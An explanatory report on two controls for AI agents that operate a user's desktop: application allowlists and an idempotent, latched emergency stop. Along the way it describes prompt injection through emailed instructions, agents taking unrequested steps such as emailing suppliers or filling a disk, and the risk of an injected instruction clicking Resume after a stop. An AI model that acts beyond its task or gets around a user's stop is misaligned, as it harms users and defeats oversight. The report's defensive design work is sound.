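# Application allowlists and emergency stops for AI agents that operate a user's desktop

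## How an AI agent operates a desktop, and what the two controls do

A desktop agent, or computer-use agent, is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent opens programs, clicks, types and reads the results until it finishes or gives up. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer agents that do this on a customer's own machine, where the customer's files and signed-in accounts are. Two controls limit the damage an agent can do. An application allowlist names the applications the agent may use, and the software blocks all others. An emergency stop, or kill switch, halts the agent regardless of what the AI model would do next.

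Suppose thirty suppliers have emailed invoices, and the user wants the total of each one in a spreadsheet. The agent needs only a mail program and a spreadsheet program. The work is not hard for a person, but it is dull, so people would like to hand it over.

### The cycle of looking and acting

The model at the centre of the agent takes in text and images and returns only text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, turns that text into clicks, keystrokes and commands. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, the developer documentation for the company's first public version, describes the exchange. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request to use one of them, such as a left click at certain coordinates. The harness performs the click and returns the result, and the exchange repeats until the model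 answers with ordinary text instead of another request.

In the invoice job, the harness captures the screen with the mail program open. The model locates the first message and outputs a command to click it. The harness clicks, the message opens, and the harness sends back a new screenshot. The model can now read the total, so it outputs commands to bring up the spreadsheet, then click a cell, then type the number. Another screenshot would show whether the number is in the right row, but the model may not check it. Anthropic warned in 2024 that its model Claude sometimes assumed an action had worked without checking, and that its mouse clicks on spreadsheet cells were unreliable.

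The screenshots a model receives can be fairly coarse. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, shrinks every screenshot before the model sees it. *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Anthropic's guide to the command-line version, gives the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro, whose screenshots shrink from 3456 by 2234 pixels to roughly 1372 by 887, about a sixth as many pixels. Some harnesses also give the model the accessibility tree, the operating system's own list of the buttons, fields and menus on the screen, which exists mainly for screen readers and similar aids. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a typical test setup in which the agent always receives screenshots and may also receive the tree.

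Newer harnesses also let the model take several actions before it sees the screen again. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, one reply can contain a batch of actions, which the harness performs in order before it returns the results. The model might ask for the click on the cell, the number and the Enter key in one reply. If the click misses, the number goes into the wrong cell before the model sees any result.

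All these actions pass through the harness, where both controls operate. The harness can check the target of a click against a list, or send nothing further once somebody has pressed stop, without needing the model's cooperation. But an agent can also act without controlling the screen. According to *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Anthropic's help page for its office agent, Claude first tries a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Gmail, then a browser, and only then the screen. A rule about screen control doesn't automatically cover connectors or the browser.

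### From virtual machines to the user's own desktop

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on October 22, 2024. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, a programmer's notes from launch day, Willison (2024) pointed out that customers had to provide the computer themselves. Anthropic advised them to use a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) or a container (a lighter form of the same separation) with as few privileges as possible, and its sample software came in a container. An agent isolated this way could damage little that belonged to the user.

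In *Claude Can Now Click, Type, and Work Across Your Desktop*, Ticong (2026) reported that by March 2026 Anthropic was opening screen control to paying subscribers on their own Macs. The feature was a research preview, and Claude needed explicit approval before entering each new application. Windows support followed. Anthropic now explicitly tells these users that there is no sandbox between Claude and their applications, but it still advises developers, in the 2026 edition of *Computer use tool*, to use a dedicated virtual machine or container.

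The two pieces of advice are for different people. A developer testing software can build a separate machine, but the invoice user's messages are in the mail program on the ordinary desktop, and an agent can't do the job without access to that mailbox. Still, the move to the ordinary desktop removed a barrier around the whole machine, and the approval prompt for each application now has to provide much of the protection that barrier gave.

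### Why the operating system's permissions are not enough

A Mac already asks before it lets one program control others, but an agent still needs its own list of allowed apps because the Mac's permissions cover types of action rather than individual apps. Claude Code needs two of these permissions: Accessibility, which lets it click, type and scroll, and Screen Recording, which lets it see the screen. The agent in OpenAI's Codex app needs the same two. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, checks for both, for a further permission to post input events, and for a capability grant of its own.

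The user gives these permissions to the program that runs the harness, and neither one limits that program to particular applications. In its settings for managed computers, Apple defines Accessibility as permission to "control the Mac", and screen recording as capture of the contents of the system display. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that a program with Accessibility access also gets the user's contacts, calendar and other information. MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024) quotes a macOS prompt saying that the program is requesting to bypass the system's private window picker and access the screen directly. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) lists a separate permission, Automation, for one program to control another, but an agent that works by sight and mouse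 relies on the broader permissions.

(The names are shifting. A developer who posted in *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a 2026 thread on Apple's forum, found that a test version of macOS 27 had relabelled Accessibility as "Device Control and Data Access", which is a fairer description of what the user is handing over.)

A user who grants both permissions for a task involving thirty invoices also makes it technically possible for the harness to read and click in a banking site or a company chat, because macOS doesn't limit the permissions to the two applications the task needs. The products therefore add their own layer of control. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to the Codex feature, distinguishes the macOS permissions, which let Codex see and operate applications, from Codex's own approvals, which determine which applications it may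 use. This second layer works only if the harness applies it correctly. If the harness misjudges which window is about to receive a click, the macOS permissions won't catch the error, because they allow clicks in any application.

An allowlist for the invoice job would include the mail program and the spreadsheet program. It must include at least one application, since an agent with an empty list can't use any. A blocklist lists the applications to refuse, and all others remain available, either directly or with approval. The two differ most for programs that nobody thought about. If the user installed a tax program last week and forgot about it, an allowlist would keep the agent out of it, but a blocklist wouldn't.

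Products combine allowlists and blocklists. Anthropic's office agent asks before it uses each application, so the user builds the allowlist one answer at a time. Anthropic also blocks trading and cryptocurrency applications by default and lets users add more applications to a blocklist. Codex keeps an "Always allow" list of applications it may use without asking again. Approval can also grant different levels of access, such as view only, click only or full control.

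### How much of the work agents can finish

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, provides the best public evidence on long desktop tasks. It contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One workflow, a more complex version of the invoice job, is an expense claim. The agent has to match receipts in a mailbox to bank charges, fill in an old company portal, and react to a new email that arrives halfway through.

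The benchmark produces two scores that are easy to confuse. Each task *i* earns a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, based on an average of 27 checkpoints. *RSIAgent* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, writes the two measures out for *N* tasks:

Partial = 100 × (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1) / *N*

Three tasks with scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 would give a partial score of 60 but a binary score of only 33, because the agent finished just one of them. (*RSIAgent* reports results on an 82-task offline subset, so its figures shouldn't sit beside those for the full 108.)

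| Model and setting, June 2026 | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched actions | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched actions | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5, batched actions | 13.0% | 49.5% |

The best agent finished about one task in five. It averaged 482 tool calls per task over 103 turns, or between four and five calls for each exchange with the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. On the older OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes, the leading agents score 79 to 83%. These results are for models from mid-2026, and later models may well do better.

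Copying thirty totals probably falls between the two benchmarks in difficulty. An agent has a decent chance of getting them all right, but the gap between partial and full completion should worry the user, because a column with three wrong totals looks just like a correct one.

### Three ways for the job to go wrong

Those three wrong totals would be an honest mistake, because nobody attacked the agent and it was trying to do what the user asked. Such mistakes can have worse results than a wrong number. *OSWorld 2.0* checked a subset of tasks for side effects and found an agent that uploaded a software project with a secret access key still inside it. Another agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and ran the disk down to zero. The paper also reports that agents tend to guess when they should ask, and that less than 7% of their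 activity went to detecting and repairing their own errors. An allowlist does little to prevent these mistakes when they happen inside an application the agent needs.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts text or images in something the agent reads, and the agent mistakes them for instructions. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen as parts of the same input, and it sometimes fails to work out which instructions have the user's authority. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2024 documentation that Claude will sometimes follow commands on a webpage or in an image even when they conflict with the user's instructions. In the invoice job, anyone who knows the user's address can email text that the agent may read, so one of the thirty messages might include a request for the rest of the mailbox. Anthropic now scans for signs of such attacks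 while Claude uses a computer, and tells users to stay cautious because the attacks keep changing. An allowlist limits what a successful attacker can reach, but in this case they could still reach the mail program.

A model can also exceed its task when no attacker is involved and it has read the screen correctly. If an invoice won't open, the agent might download a converter or email the supplier for another copy. Either step could be a sensible way to get the total, yet one the user never authorised. An allowlist would stop the agent from opening the converter if that were a new application, but not from sending the email. There is less public evidence for this problem than for mistakes. Anthropic's 2024 documentation lists "unexpected actions to solve problems" among Claude's limitations. On its current help page, the company says that Claude is trained to avoid risky operations such as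 moving money or deleting files, but may occasionally act outside those limits. It doesn't say how often either happens.

### What the emergency stop adds

Much of this damage would happen inside applications that the user had good reason to approve, which is why there is also an emergency stop. The allowlist restricts in advance which programs the agent may use, while the stop lets a person end the run at any point and for any reason, including a vague sense that something looks off. In Claude Code, the user can press Esc from any window, and Claude stops and hands back control. The stop has to act on the harness because the model would have to interpret a typed "please stop", perhaps alongside a hostile instruction on the screen. A stopped harness will not carry out the next click, whatever the model proposes.

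A frightened user may press the key several times, so a good stop is also idempotent, meaning that pressing it again has no further effect and never restarts the agent. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has put twelve totals in the wrong column, they stay there until somebody removes them. Somebody also has to notice the problem before they can stop the agent, which is harder than it used to be because on macOS 15 and later, Anthropic's office agent works by default in background windows while the user does something else.

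## The case for approving applications one at a time

The argument for an application allowlist starts from least privilege, an old principle of computer security. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that an entity should have the minimum privilege necessary for its function. The idea is familiar from phones, where an Android or iOS app declares which features and data it needs, the user grants or refuses them, and the operating system enforces the user's decision. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that agents need similar permissions and that the software running an agent should enforce them each time the agent uses a tool. In one of its examples, a weather tool shouldn't have access to private email.

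The principle of least privilege is hard to apply to agents. A phone app's developer knows in advance what the app will do and can list what it needs, whereas a desktop agent relies on a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. The job also changes with every request, so nobody can write one list that suits all of them. Agent providers therefore advise people to switch tools on only as they need them, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes as "manually enforced least privilege". Prompting the user to approve or refuse each application works the same way, because the user's answers together form a policy for that one job.

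The best reason to set permissions by application, rather than by anything finer, is probably that the application is roughly the smallest unit the harness can recognise reliably. Researchers have built quite detailed rules for agents that call well-defined tools, since a tool for sending email has a known purpose and a known recipient. According to the same paper, those designs don't suit agents that work through a screen. A click at certain coordinates might open a message, delete it or send it, and the harness can't tell which from the coordinates alone. But it can usually work out which program will receive the click.

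Users also recognise individual applications. The person with thirty invoices knows what is in their mail program and can decide whether Claude should use it without knowing how agents work. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* calls for permissions that are specific, understandable and tied to observable behaviour, and permission for a named program meets that standard fairly well. However, this argument relies on an analogy with phones and assumes that people read the prompt before answering it.

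The remaining argument is that the control doesn't depend on the model behaving well. *Mind the Web* (2025), a paper on the security of agents that work in web browsers, classifies such restrictions as external limits that apply regardless of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's help page tells users not to treat Claude's training as a substitute for blocking sensitive applications. A prompt injection may change the model's output, but it can't add a program to the list if only the user or an administrator can edit the list. Cua's *Set permissions* (November 5, 2026), the guide to a driver through which agents control desktops, describes one way to ensure this. The program that launches the driver sets the permissions at startup, and the agent has no command that changes them.

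### From a proposed click to a real one

A harness that enforces an allowlist does five things with each action the model proposes.

1. It identifies the target application. For a click, that is the program whose window lies under the pointer. For typing, it is the program that currently has the keyboard.
2. It looks for that application on the list. If the application isn't there, the harness refuses the action or asks the user.
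3. It checks the access tier, which determines whether the agent may only look at this application, or also click, or also type.
4. It checks the stop flag, a value in the harness that changes when somebody presses the emergency stop. This check belongs late in the sequence, because the earlier ones can take time, especially if the user had to answer a prompt.
5. It delivers the input to the operating system and reports the result to the model.

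The same procedure fits in one line. The harness permits an action *a* only if

app(*a*) ∈ *A*, and op(*a*) ∈ *T*(app(*a*)), and the stop flag is off, with *A* ≠ ∅.

Here *A* is the list of approved applications, app(*a*) is the application that will receive the action, and op(*a*) is the kind of operation, such as a click or a keystroke. *T* gives the operations that each application's tier allows. Under the last condition, the list can't be empty.

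For the invoice job, suppose *A* contains the mail program and the spreadsheet program. The agent needs to open and read messages but doesn't need to write any, so the mail program's tier allows viewing, clicking and scrolling. The spreadsheet program's tier also allows typing.

| Proposed action | On the list? | Within the tier? | Stop flag off? | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the first message | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delivers it |
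| Type a total into the spreadsheet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delivers it |
| Type a reply to a supplier | Yes | No | Yes | Refuses |
| Click in the tax program | No | Not reached | Not reached | Refuses |
| Click the next message after the user presses stop | Yes | Yes | No | Refuses |

The harness would also deliver a click on Delete in the mail program and let the agent type the wrong total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which least privilege can apply: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool, the details of the call (such as the recipient or the amount), how much data comes back, and how much authority passes to any sub-agent. An application allowlist works mainly at the first level. Tiers slightly narrow the kinds of action the agent can take, but neither control checks the recipient or the amount.

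The one-line rule doesn't fully cover some actions. A drag can start in one application's window and end in another's, so the harness should test both applications. When the model sends several actions in one reply, the harness has to repeat all five steps for each one, because the first click may bring a different program to the front. A screenshot of the whole screen shows every visible program, approved or not, so Anthropic hides the unapproved ones while Claude works. This also leaves fewer windows that a stray click could hit by mistake. In the command-line version, the terminal (the window in which the user types commands) stays visible, but Anthropic leaves it out of the screenshots, so Claude never sees its own output or the permission prompts.

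An employer may also have a list. Under OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* (November 19, 2026), an administrator sets a default of Allow or Block for all applications, then adds rules for individual ones. If several rules match, Block takes precedence, and no employee's approval can override it. In the notation above, the effective list contains only the applications that both the user and the administrator allow, *A* = *A*(user) ∩ *A*(administrator). Cua similarly uses seven layers of checks, each of which can only narrow what the others allow.

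### Why the list must name at least one application

The rule needs its last condition because some software treats an empty list as no restriction at all. If an empty list always blocked every application, the agent would be useless but safe, and the condition would hardly be necessary.

An empty allowlist has opposite meanings in two coding assistants, Cline and Claude Code. Both let an administrator list the approved MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. Cline's *MCP Server Controls* (July 27, 2026) states that an empty list in the `allowedMCPServers` setting applies no restriction. PromptArmor's settings reference, *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, describes Claude Code's `allowedMcpServers` setting this way: "Undefined = no restrictions, empty array = lockdown." An administrator who moved an empty list from Claude Code to Cline would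 go from blocking every server with that setting to blocking none.

These are lists of tool servers, but lists of desktop programs have the same ambiguity. Osaurus, a Mac program for running agents, has an application allowlist in its advanced settings. According to Osaurus's *Computer Use* (November 22, 2026), "If you add apps here, the agent can only use those apps", which implies that with an empty list the agent can use any app, subject to Osaurus's other checks. Windows has long worked this way. Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker rule behavior* explains that when a category of files has no rules, every file in it may run, but once an administrator creates one rule, only files that a rule explicitly allows may run.

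Treating an empty allowlist as permission to use every application is practical because a new installation starts with no entries, and a product that refused everything until somebody filled in a form would annoy people. But it makes the control behave strangely when a user tightens it. Cutting the list from three applications to two, or from two to one, reduces what the agent can reach, while removing the last one gives it access to the whole desktop.

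A list can also become empty by accident. A settings file may fail to load, or an administrator may misspell the name of the setting, in which case the harness finds no list. Combining lists can leave an empty one too. If the employer permits only the company's mail program and the user has approved only a personal one, no program is on both lists. So the harness has to check whether the final list is empty after combining all the others.

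Refusing to start is better than guessing which meaning the user intended. It's also slightly better than starting and refusing every action, because the user finds out immediately and the agent doesn't spend ten minutes failing. Cua's driver handles related mistakes this way. It won't start if an expected policy file is missing or invalid. In its mode for unattended agents, it also requires a separate file listing the permitted tools and resources, and if half of the required settings are missing, it stops instead of falling back to a looser mode.

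Products that ask for approval as they go need a slightly different version of the requirement, one that applies when the agent first tries to control an application. A Claude session begins with no approved applications, which is fine as long as the harness responds to an empty list by asking the user before the first action and does nothing without an answer.

An entry that matches every application passes the non-empty test but restricts nothing, because app(*a*) ∈ *A* is then true for any action and the rule's second step never refuses one. This happens in ordinary products. For TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, a tester briefly turned on an option that let ChatGPT use any application, while leaving the general permissions at the level where it should ask before doing anything critical. Those prompts may well be useful, but the application list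 no longer limits what ChatGPT can use. The non-empty requirement protects against one configuration mistake, and a harness could add a warning for entries that match everything, but neither check shows whether the applications on the list are the right ones.

### Recognising the right program

All of this depends on the first step, identifying which program owns a window. The window's title is poor evidence of this, because a program chooses its own title and browsers commonly put the name of the current web page there. If the check relied on titles, a page named "Mail" would look like the mail program. Titles are still useful for showing the user which window is involved.

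Operating systems have better identifiers than an application's name. Every Mac application has a bundle identifier, a fixed name such as com.apple.Safari, and most also carry a digital signature that ties the program to its developer. OpenAI's administrator rules use the bundle identifier on a Mac and the equivalent identifier for packaged Windows applications. For other Windows programs, they use the verified publisher and product details, and OpenAI notes that "a filename alone is not enough". Cua requires the exact bundle identifier on a Mac and the full path to the program file on Windows and Linux, and it doesn't accept the display name for launching a program. A path is more specific than a name, but it identifies a location on the disk rather than the program stored there.

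Stricter identification can block an approved program after a routine update. Apple's system for managed Macs can match programs by code hash, which identifies one exact version, or by Team ID, which identifies the developer. If the mail program updates itself overnight, its hash changes, and an allowlist based on hashes would block the invoice job in the morning. A rule based on the developer would survive the update but might also allow everything else the developer makes. macOS takes a middle course for its own permissions. Cursor's *Computer use and desktop sharing* (September 2, 2026) explains that macOS ties each grant to both the bundle identifier and the signature, so an ordinary update keeps the grant, while a copy signed by somebody else counts as a new application.

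The harness also has to identify the front window correctly at the moment the click lands, and the desktop can change while the model processes a screenshot. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the resulting input, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. In that time, a calendar reminder could appear or the user could switch to another program. A harness that identified the front window only when it took the screenshot would be relying on information several seconds old.

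The remedy is to check again just before the click. Xu built a check that compares the current screen and windows with the earlier ones, and it added less than a tenth of a second to the six seconds the model had already taken. There is always some delay between the check and the click, so some risk remains.

Repeating the allowlist check catches only some misdirected clicks. If a reminder from a program that isn't on the list has come to the front, the harness refuses the click. But if a new email arrives while the model is thinking, and every message in the mailbox moves down a row, the click opens the wrong message and the rule permits it, because the mail program is on the list. Catching this error requires comparing the current screen with the one the model last saw. OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps* (September 8, 2026), the guide to another Mac agent, describes such a safeguard, which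 requires the agent to look again before it sends any input if the window has moved or changed since it last looked. OpenWork admits that animations can cause extra pauses.

Some harnesses avoid part of the problem by sending input directly to a particular program. According to Kiro's *Computer Use* (August 31, 2026), Kiro's agent can send an action on a Mac to the target application alone, even if its window is in the background. The harness then chooses app(*a*) directly instead of inferring it from the pointer's position. On Windows, Kiro's coordinate-based clicks still move the real pointer, so whatever is under it gets the click. The same product may therefore need different checks on Mac and Windows.

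### How much an approval allows

Anthropic's *Desktop application* (September 20, 2026) describes three access tiers. Browsers and trading platforms are view only, so Claude can see them in screenshots but can't operate them. Terminals and programming editors are click only, so Claude can click and scroll but can't type or use keyboard shortcuts. Claude has full control of all other applications. The type of application determines the tier, which the prompt shows and the user can't change.

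Anthropic uses tiers to restrict how Claude can operate browsers and terminals through the screen, partly to steer it towards its separate tools for web pages and typed commands. Those tools have their own checks.

The tiers don't restrict Claude in the invoice job, because the mail program and the spreadsheet both fall under "everything else". Claude could type and send a message, although the task only requires reading mail. The click-only tier would suit the mail program, but Anthropic reserves it for terminals and programming editors. A program's tier is fixed, even though one job may require typing in that program and the next only reading.

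OpenWork instead let the user choose, at least in the September version of its guide, whether to approve reading a window, using the controls that the application exposes to accessibility software, or using the mouse and keyboard. That fits the job better but requires a more careful answer from the user. The read-only scope would still be too narrow for thirty invoices, since somebody has to click each message to open it. *Mind the Web* describes the general trade-off between limits so strict that they prevent legitimate work and limits so loose that they may miss serious attacks.

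For programs with especially broad reach, Anthropic adds a warning to the prompt. In the command-line version, Anthropic labels terminals and programming editors "Equivalent to shell access", Finder "Can read or write any file", and System Settings "Can change system settings". The prompt can also show whether Claude wants something extra, such as the clipboard, and how many other applications it will hide. These warnings give the user information they probably wouldn't have thought of. Few people approving Finder are thinking about every file on the disk. (What an agent can do to programs that aren't on the list at all is a larger problem, and a tier doesn't settle it.)

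Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about trading applications. The desktop guide of September 20 and the command-line guide of October 23, 2026 both list trading platforms as view-only. The help page for Anthropic's office agent, as of November 14, describes investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications as "blocked by default". None of the pages explains the difference. The products may differ, the default may have changed, or users may be able to lift the block and then get view-only access. The difference matters to somebody who keeps a brokerage program open, because view-only access still lets Claude see the balances on the screen. In the desktop app, that person can make sure the program is blocked by adding it to the list of denied applications. According to the October guide, the command-line version doesn't have such a list yet.

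### How long an approval lasts

An approval that lasts beyond its task gives later tasks access that nobody considered. If a user permanently approves the mail program for an invoice task on Tuesday, an agent looking for a hotel on Friday can also use the mailbox. The principle of least privilege therefore favours approvals that expire, and products differ widely in how long approvals last.

Anthropic's approvals last for the current session, except in coding sessions started through Dispatch, where they expire after 30 minutes. Dispatch lets a user send Claude tasks from a phone, so the user may be away from the computer. OpenWork's September guide limits each approval to 15 minutes, with no option to make one permanent.

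OpenAI leaves more to the user. An application on Codex's "Always allow" list stays there until the user removes it in the settings. OpenAI advises users to list only applications they trust Codex to use automatically in future tasks. *Using your computer and browser* (OpenAI, August 29, 2026) describes a similar list in the ChatGPT desktop app and suggests that users check it for access they no longer need, which is sensible but easy to forget. An employer can prevent staff from saving approvals at all.

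For agents that run with nobody present, Cua requires the permission file to include an expiry time and an idle limit. The sample file sets the expiry time to eight hours and the idle limit to 30 minutes. This requirement seems right because the expiry matters more when a person is watching less.

### Where the products differ most

Products differ in how they treat terminals, which can run almost anything the user can. Codex can't operate a terminal or itself through the screen, log in as an administrator, or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. OpenAI says it excludes terminals and Codex itself because automating them could bypass Codex's security policies. Codex can still run commands through a separate route with its own limits. OpenAI's guide listed these exclusions on May 26 and again in the version of June 7, 2026.

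UiPath, which sells automation software to companies, is more permissive with its Delegate agent. UiPath's *Security settings reference* (August 29, 2026) says that Delegate normally asks before it clicks or types, but that users can add trusted applications, which it then uses without asking. They can also add whole categories at once, including Terminals. Osaurus, by contrast, always asks before its agent uses a terminal or a password manager, even in its most autonomous setting.

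| Product and date of guide | How long approval lasts | Levels of access | Terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude desktop app, September 20, 2026 | One session, or 30 minutes through Dispatch | Three, fixed by type of application | Click only, with a warning |
| OpenAI, Codex, June 7, 2026 | Permanent if the user chooses "Always allow" | No tiers described | Excluded |
| OpenWork, September 8, 2026 | One session, up to 15 minutes | Three, chosen by the user | Excluded |
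| UiPath, Delegate, August 29, 2026 | No prompts for trusted applications | Allow, ask or block, by type of operation | User can trust the whole category |

The OpenWork row may already be out of date. OpenWork's *Use desktop apps* (November 30, 2026) describes a feature that, once an organisation enables it, lets the agent open applications and select windows automatically. After the Mac's own permissions are in place, there are "no additional chat or window approval prompts", and a new message can start another task without requesting access again. If this guide replaced the September one, OpenWork went from one of the strictest approval systems in the table to none for the individual user in under three months. The two guides could also describe different editions. Either way, a user can't assume that an update will keep existing protections.

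There is little evidence about which of these designs works best. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that developers should judge a least-privilege system by how often it refuses legitimate actions and how much work it gives the user, as well as by the attacks it prevents, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria. The vendors' guides describe their controls but give no figures for any of these measures. A short expiry and a narrow tier are both easy to defend on principle. The vendors could measure whether they make the invoice user safer or just make "Always allow" more tempting, and publish the results.

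## The case for an emergency stop that is safe to press repeatedly

An application allowlist can't prevent damage inside an application that the user has approved. If an agent handling a user's invoices starts archiving unrelated messages, the allowlist permits every click because it is in the approved mail program, but the user can still press stop.

A user who dislikes what they see can press stop without knowing the cause. The agent may have misread the screen, obeyed text in an email, or decided that the mailbox needed tidying, and the user can work out which afterwards. The stop therefore covers failures that nobody listed in advance, which a rule can't do because it has to describe what it forbids.

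A mild suspicion is enough. Stopping is worthwhile whenever

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that something is wrong, *H* is the harm that stopping now would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the interruption. If a needless stop costs two minutes and a wrong email to a supplier takes two hours to sort out, the user should stop the agent when the chance of such an email is more than 1 in 60. Few people would say they knew something was wrong at that level. But the argument works only while *C* stays small. If a stop threw away all the work so far, or might set the agent going again, people would hesitate to use it.

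The stop also works without the model's cooperation if it acts on the harness or on something below it, such as the operating system. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of harness design decisions, Joshi (2026) treats the model as untrusted, so its reply is "a request, not a decision". Factories rely on the same arrangement. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) point out in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* that the power to halt an industrial process lies outside the process. (The "kill switch" they test is instead text on a web page that a malicious agent is supposed to read and obey, and it works only some of the time.) A frozen harness can't check its own stop flag, though, so there is good reason to run the part that listens for the stop separately from the part that waits for the model.

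*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four could run autonomously with no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. These four may still have a stop control, but users may not be able to find an undocumented one quickly in an emergency.

### What a second press does

Write *s* for the state of the agent and stop(*s*) for its state after somebody presses stop. The control is idempotent if, for every *s*,

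stop(stop(*s*)) = stop(*s*)

If an agent is either running or stopped, an emergency stop that is safe to press repeatedly must satisfy stop(running) = stopped and stop(stopped) = stopped. A toggle, like the play button on a music player, fails the second condition because pressing it again restarts the agent. After *n* presses of a toggle, an agent that was running is stopped only if *n* is odd.

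An alarmed user may press the stop key several times or hold it down, which makes most keyboards send the key repeatedly. Here is what happens in the invoice job when the user presses twice.

| Event | With a toggle | With a latched stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent types totals into the wrong column | Running | Running |
| The user presses stop | Stopped | Stopped |
| The user presses again to make sure | Running | Stopped |
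| The user starts checking the spreadsheet | Running, and typing more totals | Stopped |

Software can also send a stop twice. Suppose the user sends a stop from a phone while away from the desk. The harness halts the agent, but the connection drops before its confirmation reaches the phone. The phone cannot distinguish a lost message from a lost confirmation, so it sends the stop again. If the stop is a toggle, the second message resumes the agent, and the user gets confirmation of a stop while the agent is running. A latched stop keeps the agent halted when the second message arrives, so the confirmation is accurate.

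If the phone sent the stop message only once and that message were lost, the agent would keep running. Because the stop is idempotent, the phone can safely repeat the message until it gets an answer.

A toggle can go wrong even with one press. If the agent has just paused by itself, perhaps to wait for a page to load, a user who sees something alarming and presses the button will restart it. The effect of a toggle depends on whether the agent is running or paused, which a frightened user can't easily tell.

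In many command-line programs, the first Ctrl+C asks for an orderly exit and a second one forces the program to quit. This isn't strictly idempotent, because the second press does something new. Pressing Ctrl+C repeatedly is still safe, since each press can only move the program further from running. An emergency stop has to guarantee this one-way movement, and idempotence is the simplest way to achieve it.

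A delayed copy of the message can cause a smaller problem if it arrives after the user has looked into the trouble and restarted the agent, because it will halt the new run. The phone could label each stop with the run it was meant for, and the harness could ignore stops meant for earlier runs. But a labeling mistake might then make the harness ignore a real emergency stop, which is usually worse than an unwanted one.

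### Restarting the agent

Further presses of an idempotent stop have no additional effect, but a retry timer, a scheduled task, a queued message or a restart after a crash could still set the agent going again. A latched stop prevents all of these from doing so until a person resets it.

Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code list a fix for background sessions "re-running a turn cancelled with Esc" after the software restarted a stalled session. The agent had stopped, but the record of the stop apparently didn't survive the restart. Joshi describes a similar case, in which a marker left for crash recovery remains after a deliberate stop and the harness resumes the cancelled work. His checklist therefore requires that a restart never continue a stopped turn, although he presents this as a belief he hasn't fully tested. The harness needs to save the stop to disk and read it back before it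 resumes anything.

Restarting the agent should require a separate action from stopping it. The user can stop the agent on a hunch, but needs to check its work before deciding that it is safe to continue. If the agent has put twelve totals in the wrong column of a spreadsheet, for example, it will put the thirteenth there too when it resumes. A Resume button separate from the stop key gives the user time to check, and prevents a nervous second press of the stop key from restarting the agent.

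The agent must not be able to press the Resume button. If Resume is an ordinary on-screen button in a window the agent can reach, a hostile email could include an instruction to click it, which the agent could follow as soon as anything gets it running again. OpenAI helps prevent this by barring Codex from operating itself through the screen, and Anthropic does so by keeping its own terminal out of Claude's screenshots.

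Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis includes a similar rule in its catalogue for assessing AI applications, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). The catalogue calls for a stop function that "remains active until reset" and that only explicit confirmation can reset. It bases this requirement on ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots, and applies it to AI systems whose failure could be especially dangerous.

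Often people just want the agent to wait a moment. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) calls "stop and resume" the simplest kind of intervention, and gives the example of a driver who halts automatic parking while a group of preschoolers walks past, then lets the car continue. For such moments, an agent can offer an ordinary pause button that needs no confirmation and may well be a toggle. The emergency stop should be a separate control that works whether the agent is running or paused.

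The reset should also be quick, because its effort is part of *C* in the inequality above and a tedious reset would discourage people from stopping the agent. One click on a clearly labelled button, followed by a new screenshot before the agent does anything, is probably enough for the invoice job.

### What "immediately" requires

An emergency stop has to run before any queued actions. If the harness queued it behind four clicks and a model request, it would take effect only after the damage was done. In Anthropic's desktop app, clicking the stop button interrupts Claude immediately, while a typed correction waits until the current action finishes. A typed correction is therefore useful for an instruction like "use the other column", but not when the current action is the problem.

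The harness then has to check for the stop often enough. Joshi compares checking once per step, where a step is one request to the model plus all the tool runs that follow, with checking before every tool start and every new request. Suppose one reply from the model calls for clicking a cell, typing a number, and pressing Enter, in that order, and the user presses stop just after the click. A harness that checks once per step will still type the number and press Enter. Checking before each action prevents both and requires two more reads of a stored value.

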